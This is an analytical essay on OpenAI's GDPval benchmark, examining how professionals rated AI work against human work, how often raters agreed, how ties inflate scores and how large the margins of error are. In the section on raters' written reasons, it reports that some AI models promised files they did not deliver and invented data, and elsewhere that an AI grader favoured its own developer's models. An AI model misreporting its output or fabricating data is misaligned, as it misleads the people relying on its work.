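In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals from 44 occupations compare AI work with a human professional's work on the same assignment. GDPval is probably the most prominent evidence that AI can do expert-level office work, and it includes plans, slide decks and other kinds of documents that experts have rarely rated elsewhere.

### How the test works

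OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, including finance, healthcare and government. In each sector, it chose up to five occupations whose workers earn the most in total and do most of their work on computers. Professionals with at least four years of experience, and 14 on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a work product made by a professional.

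*GDPval*, a 2026 conference poster by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, includes an example task in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii has to write a guide to making reservations, using a document of steps and another of screenshots. The guide must be a PDF that is easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for print, so a good layout is part of the assignment.

Professionals graded 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. A rater from the relevant occupation read the request and the reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average, and raters spent 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it. The judges of the Nigerian business plans usually took less time than that, and many crowd workers spend far less, so haste is less likely to explain disagreement here than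 in most studies of ratings.

Each AI model did every task three times, and three raters judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. This repetition lets researchers estimate how much a model's score depends on the attempt and how much on the rater.

### How far the professionals agreed

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a score: 1 if the rater preferred the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if the rater preferred the human's. For two raters of the same work, H₁ and H₂ are their scores:

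agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two identical verdicts count as 1, two opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie paired with a win or a loss as 0.5. On this measure, agreement between human raters averaged 70.8%.

The 70.8% figure counts a tie against a win or loss as half agreement, so it can be higher than the share of cases in which raters gave the same verdict. If no rater had declared a tie, 70.8% would mean that raters picked opposite winners in 29.2% of cases. The figure would also be 70.8% if they had given the same verdict in 60% of cases, opposite verdicts in 18.4%, and a tie against a win or loss in the remaining 21.6%.

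The figure isn't corrected for chance, and raters who guessed between a win and a loss would reach 50%. Patwardhan and colleagues write that kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are "less directly applicable" because the scores are ordered. But weighted kappa and some forms of alpha are designed for ordered scores, so this isn't a convincing reason to leave them out.

Raters agreed most about the least capable AI models, because those models' work was easier to tell from a professional's. We would expect this from restricted range. The 70.8% is an average over models of very different quality, so raters probably agreed less than that about the best ones.

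Patwardhan and colleagues also had other professionals re-examine cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to the human's. These professionals judged the AI's work better in about 23% of their ratings, acceptable but weaker than the human's in about 48%, and bad or catastrophic in about 29%. The last group includes the roughly 3% of ratings in which they judged the work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

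The recheck doesn't show that GPT-5 deserved a higher score, because the researchers rechecked only its losses, and rechecking its wins would presumably have reversed some of those too. The new raters could also see from the answer options that someone had already preferred the human's work, which may have made them reluctant to disagree. No one assessed how bad the human work was when it lost, so the 3% can't be compared with an equivalent figure for humans.

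OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. By the same formula, it agreed with human raters 65.7% of the time, about five points less than human raters agreed with each other. Much of both figures could come from guessing, so the gap may matter more than its size suggests. The grader agreed less well with people about the work of capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that AI models favour their own answers. It also had trouble with 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that required internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider the grader a full substitute for human raters, whom they still recommend.

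### Results from 2025 to 2026

The best model in the 2025 paper was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with 47.6% wins or ties. Results rose quickly after that. GPT-5.2 Thinking reached 70.9% in December 2025, according to Dataquest's *OpenAI launches GPT 5.2 with advanced research capabilities*. The 2026 poster gives roughly 74% for the top model in its updated results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, gives these figures:

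| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

The April announcement doesn't say who graded this work, and Dataquest refers only to "judges". The graders were probably human professionals, because the research institute Epoch AI, which takes its GDPval results from a public leaderboard, describes the scoring as blind comparisons by experts. But OpenAI also had a faster, cheaper automated grader, and the announcement should have said which method produced the headline number.

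If an automated grader did produce the April scores, a preference for OpenAI's models could have inflated those models' scores. That would not explain most of the rise since 2025, because Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model, reached 80.3%. But a grader that favoured AI writing in general could have raised every model's score.

Small differences in the table probably mean little. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Pro is designed for harder questions and more accurate work, yet it scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.4 Pro also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4. Raters may not have valued the extra effort, or the gaps may be noise.

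The 70.8% agreement figure from 2025 is still the best available evidence about the raters, because neither the April announcement nor the poster's text gives a newer one. That figure may not apply to the later models. When the AI wins or ties 85% of comparisons, raters can agree more often simply because most verdicts go the same way.

OpenAI appears to have given the test less prominence since then. Its September 2026 announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a step change in professional work but gives no GDPval score. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) noted the omission and said the published results therefore don't establish how well the model does across those 44 occupations. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* lists a modified version of the test, GDPval-AA v2, among the nine tests in its index of AI models.

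OpenAI gives no reason for the change. It may have made it because the test no longer separated the best models, since most of them now match or beat the human work on most tasks. OpenAI anticipated this problem in its 2025 paper and suggested replacing the human work with that of increasingly strong AI models. The test would then still be useful for ranking AI models, but it would no longer measure whether they match people.

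### What the raters wrote about formatting and accuracy

Patwardhan and colleagues categorized the raters' written reasons for their judgments of four models. The most common reason Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 lost was that they had not followed the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently promised files that they didn't deliver, ignored the reference data or used the wrong file format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, though all four models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

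Claude came first overall, even though GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as the layout of slides and documents, so raters may have rewarded attractive work over correct work.

But GPT-5's formatting faults were often serious. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had what the researchers call egregious formatting errors. Raters had good reason to mark such files down, even if the calculations were right.

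The researchers then gave GPT-5 longer instructions that told it to convert its documents to images and inspect every page before submitting them. The black squares disappeared, egregious errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The improvement suggests that formatting affects the results, but the size of the effect is unclear because the instructions may also have improved the content. They told GPT-5 to check that it had fulfilled the request and to avoid unnecessary words.

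The written reasons have limits as evidence. Each loss went into only one category, so a report with a wrong total and an ugly chart would be counted under only one of those problems. More importantly, raters can't write about mistakes they miss, such as an error in a polished spreadsheet, so the reasons can make accuracy look like less of a problem than it is.

Results also differed sharply by file format. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, while GPT-5 led on plain text. Win rates for plain text were low overall, which is surprising because these models were first built to write text. This may be because layout gave AI an advantage in the other formats, while raters of plain text had only the words to compare.

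Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work than tasks in other formats. A short message to a customer may depend on tact or knowing the business, while a spreadsheet depends more on following a procedure. Comparing formats therefore can't show that layout caused the difference. Rating the same work with and without its layout would be a better test.

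### Objections to the comparison

The comparisons were not completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the work itself unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. Raters who recognized the AI's work might have favored it out of enthusiasm for AI or marked it down out of dislike, and the results don't show which was more common.

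The researchers had a reasonable reason to leave these signs in place. Rewriting the AI's work to hide them would have changed what they were trying to measure, and a client would see the same style. The problem could easily be checked, though, by asking raters at the end to guess which work came from AI. If the AI won about as often when raters guessed correctly as when they guessed wrongly, recognizing its work probably didn't affect their judgments much. But raters might guess correctly more often when the AI's work was poor, so the comparison would need care.

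A bigger weakness is that each task seems to have only one human work product, so an AI that wins has beaten only one professional's work on one occasion. In the translation studies, the machine's ranking depended on which professional translator it was compared with, and the same could happen here with accountants or nurses.

GDPval's overall score covers 220 tasks from many professionals, so strong and weak human work should roughly balance out. OpenAI also accepted fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. The overall score is therefore a fairly convincing comparison with that group of professionals. It is much less useful for a single occupation, where the score depends on only five tasks and perhaps on one or two people's work.

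Averages over tasks also don't show how well a second professional would have done. The people who produced the human work had based the tasks on their own jobs, which may give them an advantage over anyone who has only the request and the files. Suppose OpenAI had other professionals do the same tasks and raters compared their work blindly with the originals. Claude's 47.6% in 2025 would have been as good as a typical outside professional's result if the newcomers won or tied 45% of the time, but well behind if they won or tied 60%. Judging by the published results, OpenAI has not run this comparison, which seems the most useful one to add.

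Counting ties together with wins makes parity look closer than it is. The poster describes several models as above the "50% parity line" and gives the top model's result as wins plus ties. By that measure, an AI that won 35% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 45% would score 55%, above the line, even though raters preferred the human's work more often. Two equally good producers would both score above 50% if there were any ties.

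Counting ties is defensible if an employer wants to know how often AI work would be at least as good as a professional's. The objection to counting them also matters less for the latest results. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. Publishing wins, ties and losses separately would resolve the objection, and Epoch AI shows wins alone by default.

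The tasks are also tidier than most professional work. The request contains the whole context, and the AI has one attempt with no chance to ask questions. Other professionals did rate 89% of the tasks as specified about as well as real ones. But when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5 did worse. That experiment may be unfair to the AI, because the professionals whose work it competed with presumably knew the full context and might also have struggled without it.

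### Why pass rates and preference rates differ

Agents' Last Exam and APEX-Agents also test professional work, but they use code or a rubric to check whether AI has done what a task requires, rather than comparing its work with a human's. APEX-Agents, from the AI training company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Agents' Last Exam covers 55 professional subdomains, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 53.6% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

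These scores are much lower than GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval, although most of them come from newer models. The tasks are different, but the scores would differ even on identical tasks, because a pass rate measures how often work meets a fixed standard and a preference rate measures how often one piece of work seems better than another.

Suppose a task has ten requirements and work passes only if it meets all of them. An AI meets each requirement 95% of the time and a human professional 90% of the time, independently. Raters prefer whichever work misses fewer requirements and call it a tie if the numbers are equal:

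| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Meets a given requirement | 95% | 90% |
| Meets all ten and passes | 60% | 35% |
| Wins or ties against the other | 82% | 52% |

The AI passes only 60% of the tasks but wins or ties 82% of the comparisons, because the human fails even more often. Someone who saw only one of these figures might conclude that the AI was unready for professional work (from the 60%) or that its work was nearly always good enough to use (from the 82%).

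An AI can also have a very high pass rate but a low win rate. For example, AI and human versions of a simple letter to a customer might each contain everything on the checklist 98% of the time. Raters could still prefer the human's letter in most comparisons because the human had a better sense of what would upset the customer.

A pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same test. Physicians earned less than half of the available points on HealthBench Professional, so a score well below 100% can still be higher than professionals' scores. Artificial Lawyer accepts that 59.3% isn't good enough for AI to take over a whole stream of legal work. That may be right, since an undetected failure in a contract can be expensive. But it would help to know how often lawyers pass the same tasks, and whether lawyers make the kinds of mistakes a colleague would catch.

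Which figure matters more depends on how an employer plans to use AI. A firm choosing between an AI and a junior employee to write a first draft, which a manager will check, mainly needs to know whose draft is better. If a firm wants to send AI work straight to clients, it needs to know how often the work is unacceptable and how bad the worst failures are. A narrow loss and a catastrophic one count the same in GDPval's main score.

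Some of the variation between tests comes from factors other than scoring. The Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, has people compare AI work with work by a paid professional. It uses freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis, and its main figure is the share of projects on which the AI's work is judged at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for the best model, Claude Fable 5.

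GPT-5.5 therefore counts as matching or beating professionals 84.9% of the time on GDPval and 6.3% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. Raters on the Remote Labor Index also consider whether a paying client would accept the work, which may make them stricter. But such a large gap probably comes mostly from the projects, many of which require visual, spatial or audio skills that matter less in office documents, so a claim that a model is "expert-level" should specify the kind of work.

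Researchers disagree about which professional tasks to include. OpenAI chose occupations by their economic size. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that this is the wrong way to track the best models, and that a test should concentrate on the fields where AI is likely to be most valuable. Their test includes chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scores 12% on it.

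An employer can also judge AI work by its own standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. Epoch AI's staff know what the organization needs, so they are good judges of whether it can use the work. But their verdict doesn't show whether an outside professional given the same instructions would have met the standard.

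## How much claims of expert-level AI work depend on rater noise

Rater noise has a small effect on an AI model's overall GDPval score, because the score averages almost two thousand verdicts. Based on the published figures, it probably adds half a point or less to a margin of error of 3 to 5 points. How ties are counted matters much more, and any preference the raters share might too. Patwardhan and colleagues released the requests and reference files for 220 tasks but not the ratings, so these estimates rely on summary figures and several assumptions.

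### From agreement to reliability

We assume for now that raters never declare ties, they judge independently, and the AI wins half of all comparisons. If a verdict for the AI counts as 1 and a verdict for the human as 0, the variance of the verdicts is .5 × .5 = .25.

Now take one comparison in which a share p of all qualified raters would prefer the AI's work. The verdicts on it have a variance of p(1 − p), and two raters disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is exactly twice as much. The variance due to rater noise is therefore half the disagreement rate. With GDPval's 70.8% agreement it is:

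(1 − .708) / 2 = .146

The remaining .104 is variance between comparisons, so single-rater reliability is .104 / .25, or .42. Kappa is also .42, from (.708 − .5) / (1 − .5). The average of three raters would have a reliability of .68.

Assuming an even win rate raises the reliability estimate, because most of the models behind the 70.8% agreement figure won less than half the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a 37.1% win rate for GPT-5 without ties. At that rate, 70.8% agreement implies a reliability of .37. Raters probably agreed less than average on Claude Opus 4.1, the model with the win rate closest to even. If they agreed 65% of the time, reliability would be .30.

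The recheck of GPT-5's losses offers a rough test of the 70.8% agreement figure. If raters disagree in 29.2% of pairs, then in half of those, or 14.6% of all pairs, the first rater prefers the human's work and the second prefers the AI's. GPT-5 lost 62.9% of verdicts, so a second rater should overturn 14.6 / 62.9, or 23%, of its losses. In the recheck, new raters also overturned about 23%. The match is this close partly by luck, because the new raters could infer the first verdict, but it suggests that the agreement figure is about right for GPT-5.

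### The margin of error on a win rate

Each model attempted 220 tasks three times, and three raters judged each attempt. The .104 combines two things, differences between tasks and differences between attempts at the same task, and the published figures don't separate them. The margin is widest if all of it comes from tasks, because there are only 220 of those to average over:

1.96 × √(.104/220 + .146/1,980) = .046, or 4.6 points

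If unlimited raters had judged every attempt, the margin would be 4.3 points. If all of the .104 comes from attempts instead, the margin is 3.0 points with rater noise and 2.5 without it.

The same variances can be used for a decision study:

| Design | Verdicts per model | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 220 tasks, one attempt, one rater | 220 | 6.6 |
| 220 tasks, three attempts, three raters (GDPval) | 1,980 | up to 4.6 |
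| 220 tasks, three attempts, ten raters | 6,600 | up to 4.4 |
| 660 tasks, one attempt, three raters | 1,980 | 3.0 |
| 1,320 tasks, one attempt, one rater | 1,320 | 2.7 |

Going from three raters to ten would more than triple the number of verdicts and narrow the margin by about 0.2 points. A single verdict on each of the 1,320 tasks in GDPval's full set would give a more precise score than the current design and require a third fewer verdicts. OpenAI would still need a second rater on some of the work to measure agreement between raters.

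Results for single occupations are far less certain. With five tasks, the margin of error is roughly 20 to 30 points, so a model that wins 60% of the comparisons for nurses and 40% for accountants may be equally good at both jobs.

### When raters differ in their taste for AI work

The calculation so far treats every verdict as if it came from a new rater. In practice one rater judges many pieces of work, and some raters may favour AI work in general while others dislike it. Suppose raters' personal win rates for the AI have a standard deviation of 15 points, so that about two thirds of them fall between 35% and 65%. If each rater judges an equal share of the work, the margins are:

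| Number of raters | Margin from taste alone | Total margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.0 | 17.6 |
| 44 | 4.4 | 6.3 |
| 132 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 220 | 2.0 | 4.9 |

The calculation of the total assumes that the .104 comes entirely from tasks. It also subtracts the variance due to taste (.15², or .0225) from the .146 to avoid counting it twice.

GDPval must have used more than three raters, because three different people from the relevant occupation judged each attempt. If nobody covered two occupations, there were at least 132 raters, and differences in taste would add little to the overall margin. The top row matters more for small studies, such as a company that asks three managers to compare AI memos with human ones. Giving those managers ten thousand memos would not reduce the 17 points. Messing found a similar effect in simulations of AI evaluations, where confidence intervals that ignore the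 choice of judge and instructions become more misleading as the number of test items grows.

The standard deviation of 15 points is a guess, and may be too high. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, which implies a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. With that figure, a panel of three would add a margin of 7 points instead of 17. But opinions about AI may vary more than strictness about medical criteria.

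Raters' general preference for or against AI work affects comparisons with humans much more than comparisons between AI models. If the same raters judge two models, a rater who favors AI work raises both scores, and the gap stays about the same. GDPval could therefore rank AI models well even if its raters had an unusual taste for AI work, but its comparison with professionals could be off by several points.

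### Why noise pulls win rates towards 50%

So far the win rate has meant the AI's share of all verdicts. Many readers will take it to mean the share of tasks on which the AI's work is better, and noise makes the two differ. Suppose one work in each pair really is better, in the sense that most qualified professionals would choose it, and each rater picks the wrong one with probability e. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, then:

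observed win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × true win rate

Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each rater has an error rate of e, their agreement rate of .708 equals (1 − e)² + e², which makes e .178. If the AI's work is better on 20% of tasks, it will win .178 + .645 × .20, or 31%, of verdicts.

| AI's work is better on | AI wins, single verdicts | AI wins, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
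| 20% of tasks | 31% | 25% |
| 40% | 44% | 42% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 58% |
| 80% | 69% | 75% |

Adding raters narrows the margin of error around the 31% but does not move the score closer to 20%. Using only the majority verdict from each group of three raters would bring it closer, because the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. OpenAI could publish this version of the score using the ratings it already has.

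Subtracting .5 from both sides of the formula gives:

observed win rate − .5 = (1 − 2e) × (true win rate − .5)

As long as raters are right more often than wrong, noise of this kind cannot move a model's win rate from one side of 50% to the other. It does make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. At the same error rate, a model that wins 61% of verdicts would be better on about 67% of tasks.

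A single error rate for all comparisons is too simple. With a single rate, even a model that was worse on every task would win 17.8% of verdicts, but GPT-4o won only 12.5%. Raters must make fewer mistakes when the difference in quality is large, which fits Patwardhan and colleagues' finding that raters agreed most about the weakest models. The scores of weak models are therefore probably closer to the truth than the table suggests.

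Errors that favour the AI, however, can make it win most verdicts even when its work is better on fewer than half of tasks. Suppose the AI's work is better on only 45% of tasks. When the human's work is better, raters wrongly choose the AI's 25% of the time, perhaps because a polished layout hides a mistake. When the AI's work is better, they wrongly choose the human's only 10% of the time. The AI then wins .45 × .90 + .55 × .25, or 54%, of verdicts. Two raters would agree 71% of the time, as in GDPval, so the agreement figure cannot rule this out.

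### Why the 2025 agreement figure does not fit later results

OpenAI reported 84.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.5 but gave no new figure for agreement between raters, and the 70.8% from 2025 cannot be used instead. If "win or tie" counts as one verdict and "loss" as the other, two raters who guessed at those rates would agree on .849² + .151², or 74%, of comparisons, so 70.8% agreement would be worse than chance. It would also imply a variance of .146 from rater noise alone, which is more than the total variance of .849 × .151 = .128.

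If single-rater reliability had stayed at .42, raters would have agreed on about 85% of comparisons. But there is no good reason to expect reliability to stay the same. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a test can be reliable overall and still measure the best models poorly when nearly every item is easy for them.

We can still put limits on the margin of error. Assuming OpenAI used the 2025 design and raters' tastes don't matter, the margin on the 84.9% is 1.6 points if all the variation is noise and 4.7 points if it all comes from differences between tasks. Rater noise therefore can't explain why GPT-5.5 scored 35 points above 50%, or the rise from GPT-5.2's 70.9% to the 83.0% in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. That rise was 12.1 points, and the margin on it is 7.8 points even under the least favourable split of the variance.

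Rater noise matters more for smaller gaps, such as GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4. With a reliability of .42, rater noise alone gives that gap a margin of error of about 1.7 points, and differences between attempts would widen that margin.

### What counting ties does

A rater who chose at random among win, tie and loss would give the AI 67% wins or ties. The score for genuine equality depends on how often raters declare ties. Two equally good professionals would each win half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so with a tie rate of t each would score:

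wins or ties = (1 + t) / 2

When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.2, it reported clear wins separately, so subtraction gives the ties and losses. The last column shows the score a second professional, exactly as good as the first, would get if raters declared ties at the same rate.

| Model | Wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Equally good professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 51.7% |
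| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 57.1% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert. Its score is 21 points above the 50% parity line, but only about 10 points above what an equally good professional would score. The claim still holds, because counting each tie as half a win gives the model about 60%, and even the widest margin of error, 5.7 points, leaves it above 50%. The top model on Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 poster scored roughly 74% and was presumably GPT-5.2 Pro. The poster put the parity line at 50%, but for that model it should have been at about 57%.

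Ties also affect the apparent speed of progress. The share of wins or ties rose by 32.1 percentage points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 17.8 of those points came from ties, which rose from 3.3% to 21.1%. Ties may have become more common because the AI's work was harder to distinguish in quality from a professional's. But the increase is very large, and a change in the raters' instructions could have contributed to it. OpenAI doesn't explain the increase.

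GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by 3.2 points on the headline score, which counts both wins and ties, but by 10.2 points on clear wins alone.

OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score, which is 61.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Dropping the ties would give 63.1%, so raters may instead have had to pick a winner in every case. If so, they gave the AI 11.2 of the 21.1 percentage points that had been ties, or about half. That would mean the ties were close calls and that counting each as half a win is reasonable.

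When ties count as successes, noise pulls scores towards 67% instead of 50%, provided that raters who guess choose each of the three options equally often. Raters would have an error rate of 17.8% if they guessed on 35.5% of comparisons, since half of all guesses between two options are right. If they guessed that often among three options, a true score of 45% would appear as 0.645 × 45% + 0.355 × 66.7%, or 53%, so random noise could move a model from below 50% to above it. Raters can't have guessed that often with GPT-5, because a third of such guesses would be ties, and a tie rate of 3.3% means that at most 10% of verdicts were such guesses. The tie rate for GPT-5.5 is unknown.

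If raters declared ties as often for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.5 won 63.8% of comparisons and lost 15.1%. A professional exactly as good as those it was compared with would have won or tied 60.6%, about 24 points below GPT-5.5's 84.9%. If raters' preferences added 10 points to the AI's score, they could account for nearly all of GPT-5.2 Thinking's lead but less than half of GPT-5.5's.

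### Single-rater reliability across the cases

Experts can agree even less about business advice than they do in GDPval. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts rated AI answers about management decisions. The average correlation between two experts was .158, partly because nearly all the scores were close to the maximum. The study uses this figure as a benchmark for the correlation between an AI judge's scores and the average of all 16 experts. A fairer benchmark is the correlation between one expert's scores and the average of the other 15, which should be about .34.

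The table lists the main cases. The last column shows how many raters each work would need for their average rating to reach a reliability of .80, rounded up.

| Work | Raters | Single-rater reliability | Raters needed for .80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 NIH grant proposals | Scientists | .08 | 46 |
| Fiction, quality before fine-tuning | General readers | .08 | 46 |
| News translations (2018) | Professional translators | .13 to .32 | 9 to 27 |
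| AI answers on management decisions | Experts | .158 | 22 |
| Start-up business plans | Investors | .25 | 12 |
| HealthBench replies, one criterion | Physicians | .25 | 12 |
| Mental health replies, eight scales pooled | Psychiatrists | .27 | 11 |
| Machine learning papers | Two separate committees | .29 | 10 |
| College essays, no common standard | Readers from six fields | .31 | 9 |
| Intelligence reports | Trained raters with a rubric | .37 | 7 |
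| Fiction, quality before fine-tuning | Trained writers | .41 | 6 |
| GDPval (2025), at an even win rate | Professionals in the occupation | .42 | 6 |
| Short answers about poems | Trained graders with a rubric | .76 | 2 |
| Chatbot conversations about suicide risk | Trained clinicians with a detailed rubric | .77 | 2 |

These coefficients are not all the same statistic, and the works vary more in quality in some rows than in others, so small differences between rows mean nothing. GDPval's professionals agreed with each other more than most other raters who worked without a detailed rubric. That may be because they spent an hour or more on each comparison, but the weak AI models in the sample also made agreement easier.

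The last column applies to decisions about individual works. A firm that wants to know whether an AI's memo is better than an employee's on one assignment would need six professional reviewers at a reliability of .42. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that one review costs $86 on average and that having a professional do the task costs $361, so six reviews would cost $516, more than the work itself. A firm that wants to know how often the AI does better across hundreds of assignments can use one rater for each.

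### Disagreement among AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper, but they disagree too, and Messing measured where their disagreement comes from. Three AI models judged whether 141 replies from four AI systems were safe. The replies answered prompts about hazards such as hate speech and self-harm. Each judge assessed every reply eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three randomness settings. The 50,760 verdicts cost about $12.

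The item-by-judge interaction was the largest variance component, at 43.9% of the total, meaning the judges disagreed about which particular replies were unsafe. The wording of the instructions and the randomness setting each accounted for less than 5%. Because every judge assessed every reply many times, Messing could separate consistent disagreements between judges from random variation. None of the human studies in the table published data that allow this separation.

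The exact percentage deserves little weight because the judges called 94% of the replies safe, and a few borderline cases produced most of the disagreement. Leaving out one judge at a time gave values from 33% to 45%, and the share was 87% on a log-odds scale. In a separate check, the interaction made up 60.6% of the variance when the judges were three leading commercial models, compared with 23.8% for the original group, which included a smaller model. The disagreement is therefore unlikely to have come only from a weak judge.

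For the safety test, Messing estimates that doubling the number of replies would reduce the error variance by 38.7%, and that relying on one judge would increase it by 106%, widening the margin of error by about 44%. A 95% confidence interval that ignored the choice of judge and instructions contained the true value only 80% of the time.

### Ratings that would answer the open questions

GDPval's published figures leave several sources of error unidentified, and each needs a different kind of record:

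| Unknown | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Whether the AI's results vary by task or by attempt | Verdicts labelled with the task and the attempt |
| How much raters differ in their taste for AI work | An anonymous code for each rater, with verdicts on several tasks |
| Whether a rater's opinions are stable or erratic | A second verdict from the same rater on the same work, weeks later |
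| How well another professional would score | A second human work product for each task, rated blind |
| Whether raters share a preference or miss the same errors | Ratings of work with planted errors, and of versions that differ only in length or layout |

OpenAI presumably already has the records in the top two rows and could publish them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI systems that mark essays, describes a standard way to analyze such data. The many-facet Rasch model estimates a rater's severity separately from the ability of the person being rated and the difficulty of the task. It would work only within occupations, because raters judge only tasks from their own occupation. If the AI scores higher in nursing, the Rasch model can't distinguish better work from nurses being more generous to AI.

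To measure how consistent individual raters are, OpenAI would have to ask some professionals to repeat their reviews. At $86 each, 200 repeat reviews would cost about $17,000.

The lack of a second professional is a larger gap. The margins above assume that the human work on different tasks came from different people. In the extreme case where one person produced all five pieces in each occupation, and differences between those people accounted for all of the .104, the margin would be 9.7 points instead of 4.6. The true margin is probably closer to 4.6, since OpenAI recruited at least five professionals for each occupation.

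A second work product for each of the 220 tasks would cost about $79,000 at Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate, and three ratings of each would cost another $57,000. These estimates use median wages, so experienced professionals would probably charge more. But at the same prices, the nine ratings per task that OpenAI collected for each AI model would come to about $170,000. For about $136,000, OpenAI could measure a second professional's score to within about 5 points and use that score as the benchmark instead of 50%.
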